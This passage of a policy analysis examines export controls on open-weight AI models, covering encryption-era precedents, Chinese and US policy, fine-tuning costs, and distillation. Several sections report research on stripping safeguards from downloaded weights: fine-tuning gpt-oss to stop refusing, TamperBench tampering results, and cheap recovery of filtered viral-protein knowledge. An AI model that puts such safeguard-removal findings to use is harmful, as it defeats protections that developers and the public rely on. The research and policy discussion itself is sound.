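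Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to whichever model they choose. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's users tend to be developers comparing prices, so the 2026 figure probably overstates the Chinese share of all AI use, but it does show that customers willing to switch have alternatives.

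### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The comparison with American encryption controls is useful, but the details matter more than the familiar summary suggests.

Until late 1996, the State Department controlled encryption exports, and companies could get quick approval only for weak software, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about a trillion, and an attacker can try them all. In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez did this in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Netscape gave foreign customers a browser with 40-bit keys and American customers a version with 128-bit keys, which would have taken him 2^88 times as long.

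Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. American officials investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then, volunteers in Europe and New Zealand had helped write a second version, which used a cipher developed in Switzerland. Because export controls did not cover printed books, Zimmermann's supporters also printed PGP's source code and shipped the books to Europe, where volunteers scanned thousands of pages and rebuilt the program.

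Foreign companies were meanwhile selling their own products. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to competitors the controls did not cover.

Daniel Bernstein brought the best-known lawsuit. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. In May 1999, two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel agreed with him that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants could not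 get a court to review a refusal.

The decision in *Bernstein* was narrower than the proposition people often cite it for, that code is speech. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but they expressly declined to hold that all software is expressive, and they did not rule on object code. The court withdrew the decision a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were unconstitutional. In an earlier case, *Karn*, a judge had sided with the government over a disk of source code that anyone could legally export as a printed book.

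The January 2000 rules let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single review. People could post source code online if they told the government where to find it.

The controls failed to stop anyone who was determined to get strong encryption. They worked better on the many people abroad who used whatever encryption came with their browser. Several years of weak default encryption may well have been useful to an intelligence agency that read foreign messages in bulk. A control on weights might similarly influence which models ordinary foreign businesses use, but that would be little help against a rival military.

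### Where weights differ from encryption

The important ideas in encryption were short and public, so a competent programmer could write a working program from a published description. In 1995 Adam Back implemented one well-known method in so few lines that people printed the code on T-shirts. Controlling the program therefore meant trying to control knowledge that foreigners already had.

Weights are different because knowing how a developer made them does not give you the numbers. Someone who had read everything Moonshot AI has published about Kimi K3's design would still need the weights, or enormous computing power and data to train a similar model. Printing the weights in books would also be impractical, since Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 560 million pages at 5,000 numbers a page.

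The history of encryption is a good guide to published weights but not to secret ones. Once a weights file is public, it spreads at least as easily as the encryption program PGP did. But a rival cannot recreate secret weights from a description, as it could with encryption software, so secrecy protects weights much more than it could protect encryption.

The foreign supply of open models is also more fragile than the foreign supply of encryption software was in the 1990s. Hundreds of small companies and hobbyists could write encryption software, and no government could have stopped them all. Strong open models come from a small number of companies, many of them Chinese, which need large data centres and have to stay on good terms with their own governments. If those companies stopped publishing, people would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those models would gradually fall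 behind newer ones.

### Licensing a release before it happens

Khawam argues that export controls need a chokepoint. An obvious candidate is the moment before publication, when the developer still has the only copies of the weights. The government could require a licence to release any model above some level of capability. In the United States, this requirement would raise the question that the judges in Bernstein left open.

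Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is, because nobody writes them line by line or reads trillions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. But the Supreme Court has treated creating and sharing information as speech, researchers study published weights, and a company that releases a model shows other scientists something about how to build one. A related dispute is whether the First Amendment covers what models write. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026), the law professor Alexander Tsesis argues that models lack the consciousness of human speakers, and that this matters to the question. Even if he is right, people publish weights, and a court could protect that act without deciding that a model can speak.

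Courts might well take a middle course and treat model weights as speech that the government can restrict because of what it does when run. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court took this view of a program for unlocking DVDs. Under that approach, the government has to show that a restriction serves an important interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary. The availability of foreign models would then matter in court as well as in policy. The government would struggle to justify suppressing an American model if anyone could download an equally good Chinese one, but would have a much better case for restricting a model well ahead of anything public.

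Vagle accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections either way. The usual model is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. It requires a quick decision and prompt court review, and the censor must go to court and prove the case. For weights, this might give BIS a few weeks to examine a model before it had to persuade a judge, in a closed hearing if necessary, that releasing it would be dangerous.

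This seems sensible even if security is the only concern. If the government licensed releases without these protections and then lost in court, developers could publish every model it had held back, and the government could never recall them. But a few weeks may be too short to find out what a new model can do.

The Just Security article on open-source models argues that export controls on open models would effectively end open access, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads one. It proposes instead that developers assess the risks of each model, with independent oversight, then restrict the most dangerous models to vetted researchers and publish the rest. This would also address misuse by Americans, which export controls do not cover. But Meta's experience with LLaMA suggests that the vetted researchers would have to use the model on someone else's secure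 computers, since one leaked copy would defeat the restriction.

### Whether restrictions push users somewhere worse

*The Open-Weight Paradox* gives the fullest version of another objection. It argues that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will use AI through informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or move to providers outside Western rules. Many countries have little other choice. According to research it cites, only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the kind of chips AI needs.

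Its evidence that restrictions displace use is less direct. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns a restriction on open weights or measures how many people would end up with a more dangerous model.

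How much oversight is lost when people switch models depends on what they were using before. The developer of an American open model can't see what people do with it on their own computers, so little oversight is lost if they switch to a Chinese open model. Much more is lost when they leave a hosted American model for one they download. The objection is therefore stronger against orders like the one in June than against a licence for open releases.

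Restricting American open models would have another drawback. A Just Security article from August 2026 argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model themselves and will adapt open ones, so shutting down American releases would steer them towards Chinese models. Some are already choosing Chinese models without any such ban. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. This shift reduces American influence, and perhaps American business, but it does not by itself give a hostile government any ability it lacked.

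### What Beijing has restricted

Foreign availability depends heavily on the Chinese government, which may set limits of its own. In July 2026, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, both closed and open. Officials were worried about American models such as Mythos. Two of Reuters' sources said any limits might apply only to future models.

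China's ministries of commerce and science published a draft on October 16. The Chinese state media report *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says it would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of exports that are banned or need permission. The strictest rules depend on training data. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Rules based on data categories avoid the trouble BIS had with counting operations, but they would let through a very capable model trained on ordinary text.

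*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes exemptions in China's draft export controls much like those in the American rule of 2025. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs, and technology that is already public would be outside the controls. Most other AI technology would remain free to export, with simplified licensing for open-source releases. Public comments closed on November 15, but companies had to start registering certain transfers on the day the draft appeared. Within days, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights. Neither company had confirmed this when Reuters asked.

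Beijing has therefore not stopped open releases, and the draft would probably allow most of them, but Beijing has added a point at which officials can look at a model before it leaves the country. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which companies could freely release basic models, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. They explain that Beijing would be reluctant to go much further because open releases help make up for a shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a common model to design for. Americans who argue that downloadable Chinese models make controls pointless are relying on a policy that suits Beijing for now and that Beijing could change.

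### What Washington has done about Chinese models

American measures have mostly targeted Chinese companies and have done little about the files those companies publish. In January 2025, BIS added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to its Entity List, which restricts what others may send to a listed company but not what that company gives away. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 seventeen months later. On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies it believes support the Chinese military, according to *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026), a notice from CISTEC, a Japanese centre that studies trade controls. That list mainly affects whom the Pentagon may buy from, and a private American company can still download Alibaba's Qwen models.

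Bans on Chinese apps do not help either. The Atlantic Council observes that these bans are meant to stop apps from sending users' input to China, while an open model on the user's own hardware sends nothing anywhere. The Council calls the application of export controls to a Chinese model file already in Frankfurt or Dallas "unsettled at best". For published weights, the better reading is that export controls don't apply, because section 734.7 does not distinguish between American and foreign publishers.

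Tech Policy Press reports that during 2026 administration officials suggested going further, with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for Chinese companies' alleged distillation of American ones. Lawfare describes a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations replied with a letter opposing broad restrictions. In the version published by Microsoft (2026), they argue that open models give Americans more control over the technology they rely on.

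Sanctions would face their own legal obstacle, because the main sanctions statute does not let the president regulate the import or export of "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that limit to block restrictions on TikTok, but it is unclear whether a court would treat weights as informational materials. Liability for hosting would avoid that question and would probably be effective within the United States, because large models need data centres, whose owners can be held liable. It might punish Chinese developers by making them lose American customers, but people abroad would keep their copies of the models.

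## What fine-tuning can and cannot add to weights someone already has

The second premise of the case against controls is that anyone who holds strong weights can adapt them cheaply. This is true of many useful changes, such as making a model follow instructions or teaching it a neglected subject, but much less true of matching a stronger model.

### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning uses the same procedure as pre-training but on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Suppose a company wants a model to answer customers' questions in Swahili. It collects a few thousand questions with good answers, and a training program goes through them one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). For each token, four things happen:

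1. The model reads the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token.
2. The program takes the probability p that the model gave to the token the human actually wrote, and calculates the "loss", −ln p. If p was 0.02, the loss is 3.9, and if p was 0.5, the loss is 0.7.
3. The program works out how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss.
4. It moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

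In practice, the program averages steps 2 and 3 over many tokens before it updates the weights. After enough rounds, the model's answers resemble the examples in format, tone and some of their content. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training models, describes this as imitation and warns that a model that only copies a demonstrator can at best match the demonstrator.

Developers can get past that ceiling with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers don't have to supply example answers, but they need a reliable way to check the attempts, which is why the method works best for mathematics and code. It also takes more compute per example, since the model has to generate every attempt.

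### Training a small correction

Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory. A model with 70 billion weights occupies 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Training all of them typically requires about 16 bytes per weight, because the program also has to store the change it is calculating for each weight and running averages of earlier changes. That comes to 1.1 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 14 Nvidia H100 chips.

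Most people who adapt open models avoid this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). QLoRA, the method behind the $200 figure, is a variant of it. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices, and LoRA adds a small trained correction to each original matrix W0:

W = W0 + BA

where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their product has the same shape as W0. (In practice, a fixed scaling factor multiplies BA.) B starts out as all zeros, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

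A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds 67.1 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, each holds 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, so the program trains 262,144 numbers instead of 67.1 million, or about 0.4 percent of the total. The 16 is the "rank" of the correction, and it limits what the correction can do because every row of BA has to be a mixture of the same 16 rows of A.

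Hu and colleagues used LoRA to reduce the number of trained parameters in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three. LoRA also saves some computation. Full training performs six operations per weight for each token, two of which calculate how to change that weight. LoRA skips nearly all of that calculation. This is consistent with Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to using the method, which reports that LoRA needs about 67 percent of the usual compute.

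The restriction on rank rarely matters for fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples, in experiments that Hugging Face's guide reproduces. LoRA learned less efficiently when the dataset was too large for the small matrices to absorb. It is therefore a poor substitute for pre-training, but good enough for most of what people want to do with downloaded weights.

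The changes made by fine-tuning can fit in a small file. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) counts about 81 million trained parameters in a rank-32 correction to Qwen2.5-7B, one of Alibaba's open models. That is roughly one percent of the model's size, or about 160 megabytes. The file is useless without the original weights, but someone who has them only needs to receive this file to add a new specialism to the model.

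### What the training costs

In 2025, BIS estimated training compute as about 6 × parameters × tokens. Pre-training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning all of that model's weights on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10^19, which is 150,000 times fewer.

To turn operations into money, one needs a speed and a price. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, assume that an H100 runs at 34 percent of its theoretical speed and costs $4 an hour. On those assumptions, the chip time for several jobs would cost roughly the following:

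| Job | Operations | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 5.2 million | $21 million |
| Fine-tuning that model on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^19 | 35 | $140 |
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10^18 | 4 | $16 |
| Fine-tuning Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) on 100 million tokens | at most 1.7 × 10^21 | at most 1,400 | at most $5,600 |

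Market prices are in the same range. According to *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning service, Tinker, charges $0.44 per million tokens to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, or $44 for 100 million tokens. For small models, Huynh estimates that such services cost two to four times as much as the chips alone. Customers don't need to own chips even for very large models. By December 2025, Tinker had added Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

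The table leaves out staff, failed attempts and data, and data can easily cost the most. Hiring writers at ten cents a word to produce 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, would cost $7.5 million. People therefore use existing text, another model's answers, or much smaller sets of examples.

### After the LLaMA leak

The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA showed early on how quickly outsiders can adapt a model and how little this adds to the knowledge in its weights. Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and the weights leaked on March 3, as CyberScoop reported. By the next day, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*, a user had the smallest version running in about 22 gigabytes of memory, which an expensive gaming graphics card could provide.

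LLaMA was a base model that continued text, so it might respond to a question with three more questions. On March 13, ten days after the leak, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that they had trained on another model's answers to follow instructions. The newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA* notes that they held back the trained weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, but before the end of March, hobbyists had used LoRA to train similar versions and were sharing them.

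These versions could answer questions, draft emails and write simple programs, and they were far more pleasant to use than the original, but their general knowledge had hardly changed. Meta's LLaMA paper reported that the largest LLaMA model answered 63.4 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and 68.9 percent after brief fine-tuning on instructions. GPT-4, which OpenAI released eleven days after the leak, scored 86.4 percent, so fine-tuning had closed about a quarter of the gap between the two models.

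### How widely people adapt open models now

People now adapt open models on a much larger scale. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models on its site by the end of 2025, and found that users were increasingly making fine-tuned versions and adapters, such as the small LoRA corrections. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, it counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with about 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of the year. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives.

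These counts can overstate how many models people have adapted. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* points out that this is about twice Hugging Face's figure. Even the lower figure includes many files that nobody has really adapted. Hugging Face's third-largest source of derivatives was Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed copies and copies prepared for fine-tuning.

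*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter count, which leaves out models with five downloads or fewer and copies merely repackaged to run on a home computer. By this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. The report also found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three quarters of downloads, so much of this activity probably involves small models that are well behind the frontier. A typical open model also attracts far less attention than Qwen. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face as family trees, gives the example of an IBM Granite model with 146 derivatives.

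The strongest open models are harder for individuals to adapt. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fill the memory of 35 H100s before any training starts. This is no obstacle to a government or a company, and a service can share the machines among many customers. But the hobbyist with a gaming card, who often comes up in arguments about open weights, is usually working with a much weaker model.

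None of these counts measures how much better the adapted models are. Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and the non-profit SecureBio, measured this for protein language models, a specialised kind of model that learns from the amino acid sequences of proteins much as ordinary language models learn from text. They trained several models without any viral proteins, a precaution some developers take, and then fine-tuned them on the missing sequences.

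Fine-tuning brought the models back to the level of same-sized models trained on viral proteins from the start. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost between $47 and $79 in chip time on a test of filling in hidden parts of viral proteins, and about $16 to $24 on a test of predicting the effects of mutations. The original pre-training took about 5.7 × 10^21 operations by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, and even the more expensive recovery took less than 0.5% of that. The models became slightly worse on other proteins.

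This is good evidence that a small amount of training can teach a model a subject it has missed. But the researchers already had the relevant data, and they were trying to match a model of the same size. Fine-tuning gave the 3-billion-parameter model a missing specialism but did not make it equal to a much larger one.

### What OpenAI could add to gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the most relevant test before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model with further training. They assumed an attacker with a strong technical team and a seven-figure budget for chip time who could not train an equally good model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using the reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

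OpenAI fine-tuned one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. It compared these with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3. O3 was stronger than gpt-oss, and OpenAI had judged it to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices significant help with creating known biological threats.

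The biology version improved substantially on many tests. It improved most on a set of free-response questions on which the original had scored zero because it refused to answer. The researchers attribute most of the overall gain to the end of refusals and to better use of a web browser. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical know-how and lower on OpenAI's other tests. In tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had made training data specifically for that task.

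Training the cybersecurity version on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles hardly improved it. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose, but the increase could have been chance. On simulated computer networks, where a model has to string together a whole attack, every model including o3 scored zero without hints. The researchers tried several other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful solutions, but none added more than four percentage points. The model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too early, and training on more puzzles didn't fix these problems.

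OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge ways they could have underestimated the danger. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they didn't put back the documents OpenAI had removed from the pre-training data. On the other hand, they did not fine-tune the competing open models or give them the same tools, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning, and an attacker who starts with a less finished model has more to gain from fine-tuning.

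Few developers have repeated the exercise. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Researchers have done similar work on specialised biological models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) assumes an attacker who can fine-tune a downloaded model on public biological data, and experiments by Maiwald and colleagues show how little that can cost. Nobody seems to have published a worst-case study of a 2026 model as strong as Kimi K3, so the gpt-oss results may well be an outdated guide to what a well-funded attacker could now build.

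New models have improved faster than fine-tuning improved gpt-oss. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies assessed Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, released about a month earlier, and 28.5 for the leading American models. OpenAI's study used different networks, so its scores are not directly comparable with these. But someone who wanted a better open model for hacking in 2025 would probably have done better to wait a year than to spend a million dollars fine-tuning gpt-oss.

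### Does fine-tuning create abilities or bring them out?

The gpt-oss results fit a common view among researchers that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model learned in pre-training. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes training a model to reason step by step with a small number of examples. It takes a strong form of this view, concluding that the examples taught the model only to write out reasoning it could already do, and that no later training can draw out an ability the model never acquired in pre-training.

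If that is right, no amount of fine-tuning would bring a rival's weak weights to the frontier, and a control on strong weights would deny the rival capabilities that fine-tuning cannot provide.

One way to test whether fine-tuning has added a new ability is to let the original model try each problem many times. Suppose it solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts. With 256 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92 percent. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 50 percent, the model will seem far more capable on a single attempt, even though the original could already find the solution. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews several such experiments. In one, Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning clearly beat their base models on a single attempt, but that the base models often caught up when both had enough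 attempts.

Some successful corrections are very small, which also supports this view. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of Qwen2.5 with 8 billion parameters reached 91 percent on a test of school mathematics after training only 13 numbers. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, which is too little to store the mathematics the test requires. The choice of model probably helped. Thinking Machines Lab used a Llama model for its main mathematics experiments because Qwen's pre-training included data that improves performance in the subject.

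Thinking Machines Lab argues more generally that each attempt in reinforcement learning gives the model roughly one bit of information, which is whether the attempt succeeded. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, on 5.3 million attempts, or about 660 kilobytes of information. That is smaller than many photo files and far too little to hold much new knowledge of the world.

A small amount of information can still be worth a lot, as with the combination to a safe. During training, R1-Zero's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent. DeepSeek put the cost of the additional training that turned its V3 base model into R1, including the work on R1-Zero, at $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for V3 itself. Whether this training created an ability or brought out one that V3 already had, it turned a good model into one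 of the best in the world at the time, for about 5 percent of V3's cost.

In some experiments, however, training does seem to add a new ability. Qu describes one by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models to apply simple functions f and g separately but never showed them the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and they could use the skill in new settings. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models also learned from viral sequences they had not seen before. The claim that no later training can add an ability is therefore too strong, at least if it covers ordinary fine-tuning on new data.

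*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that a better score after training does not settle the matter, since either process can produce one. It suggests asking what a model can reach in practice with a limited number of attempts and a limited amount of training. Qu takes a similar approach and distinguishes three situations:

- If the model already solves the task occasionally, reinforcement learning can make it do so reliably.
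- If the model has all the necessary skills but almost never combines them, reinforcement learning may get nowhere, because every attempt fails and no attempt scores better than another.
- If the model lacks some of the skills, someone has to teach them first, with new data or a stronger model's answers.

Qu tested this on artificial tasks with three small language models. Some of them had mastered every individual skill but still learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. Reinforcement learning worked well after the models were given a modest number of examples showing how to combine the skills. Small models on artificial tasks are only a rough guide to frontier models, but this is a plausible explanation for why OpenAI's cybersecurity training achieved so little on long attacks.

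How much reliability matters also depends on what the user wants to do. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would take 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional hacking puzzles. Someone looking for flaws in a program on their own computer can make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network usually can't, because the failures would alert the defenders. Fine-tuning can therefore be very valuable to the intruder even if it only makes an existing ability reliable.

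A strong base model is therefore the most important asset for export controls to protect. A company that obtained one could spend a few hundred thousand dollars on further training and get most of the benefit of the original developer's investment. Spending the same amount on a weak base model would produce a good specialized model, and perhaps one that reasons much better than before, but probably not one that matches frontier models.

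### Whether developers can make weights resist change

Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make the safeguards harder to remove, but by 2026 none of the methods that developers apply after pre-training worked well.

Casper and colleagues found that inventors of protections against hostile fine-tuning often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. They also found that when other researchers test the same kinds of protection, the best hold for only several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which makes them unattractive to developers who want people to use the model.

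*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of a Llama model trained to resist changes, and scored their answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or useless answer, to 1, for full and convincing help. At least one form of tampering pushed every model above 0.74 while leaving its general ability largely intact. These 21 models had at most 8 billion parameters, but *TamperBench* also tested models with 32 and 70 billion.

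Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training works better. In an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, cited by Maiwald and colleagues, restoring the missing knowledge to a 6.9-billion-parameter language model took up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. That is far more than several hundred steps, but it would still cost less than $100. Researchers usually report resistance to fine-tuning in steps, which makes progress look more impressive than reporting it in dollars would.

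Restoring the missing ability to the 3-billion-parameter protein model would have to cost 240 to 400 times as much as it does now to match the cost of training the model again. No published method raises the cost nearly that much. Casper and colleagues doubt that models can be made resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier, and they point out that a model that knows nothing about a subject can still answer questions about it if given the right textbook.

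Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The $100 estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training material and knows how to use it. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much these requirements limit attackers. They probably stop some amateurs, but a government laboratory has specialists who can find or write the missing material, so tamper resistance does little to delay the rivals that export controls mainly target.

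## Copying a model's abilities from its answers

The third premise of the case against controls is that a rival can copy a model's abilities from its answers, without having the weights. Experiments support this for skills such as mathematics and coding, if the rival already has a good base model. The evidence is weaker for broad knowledge and long tasks. Chinese companies have collected answers from American models on a very large scale, but industry observers disagree about how much of China's progress this explains.

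### How a student learns from a teacher

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave distillation its name in 2015, when they were looking for a way to compress a large model into a small one. A language model gives every possible next token a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities:

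p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

L = −Σ_i p_i ln q_i

Here p_i is the probability the teacher gives to token i, q_i is the student's probability for the same token, and L is the loss that training reduces. T is the temperature, and setting it above 1 evens out the probabilities, so the student learns more from the teacher's less likely tokens.

Suppose a text begins "The patient has a", and T is 1. The teacher gives "fever" a probability of 0.70, "cough" 0.25 and "rash" 0.05, while the student gives them 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The loss is 0.95, and it falls to its minimum of 0.75 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. From this one position in the text, the student learns that "fever" is the most likely word and that "cough" is much more likely than "rash".

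Companies that host models don't normally reveal all these probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that people now mostly use "distillation" to mean training on text that a stronger model has written. This is ordinary fine-tuning on examples written by the teacher. If the teacher writes "fever", the student's loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.92, and the student learns nothing from that example about how likely "cough" is compared with "rash".

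The student can still learn the difference from many examples. If the teacher answers 1,000 times, it will write "fever" about 700 times and "cough" about 250 times, and the student's average loss will be close to the 0.95 in the original method. Written answers therefore carry the same information, but the developer needs more of them. Their advantage is that the teacher and student can have different architectures and divide text into different tokens.

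Worked solutions are more useful than bare answers for training a student model. The answer to a competition problem may be a single number, while a reasoning model's solution can run to thousands of tokens, including false starts and checks, and the student learns from every token. Developers of hosted models now usually hide this reasoning or show only a summary. Interconnects suggests that Google probably began hiding Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation.

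A teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, which helps with tasks that a program can't easily check, such as writing a clear report. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it doesn't have to imitate the teacher's style and may become more capable than the teacher.

In all these cases, only text crosses a border. DeepSeek trained a family of student models on about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts at around 4 billion tokens. That is roughly 16 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A licence requirement for weights does not cover this text, and no court has tested the argument that access to a model amounts to releasing it. The student's weights also contain none of the teacher's numbers, so nobody could prove the copying by comparing the two files.

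### Imitation of style in 2023

Alpaca, which Stanford researchers built after the LLaMA leak, made distillation look almost free. The researchers took 175 sample tasks from an earlier project, Self-Instruct, and spent less than $500 to have an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generate 52,000 more with answers. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison of answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003, the researchers preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

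Later that year, Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested whether such students were that good, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the students had improved little or not at all on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, and had become worse on some. Their answers sounded confident and well organised, and the raters often missed the errors.

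Narrow imitation worked better. When the Berkeley researchers trained a student model on thousands of ChatGPT's answers to trivia questions, its score on a trivia test rose substantially. They concluded that developers of open models would gain more from a better base model than from more imitation.

### Students of reasoning models

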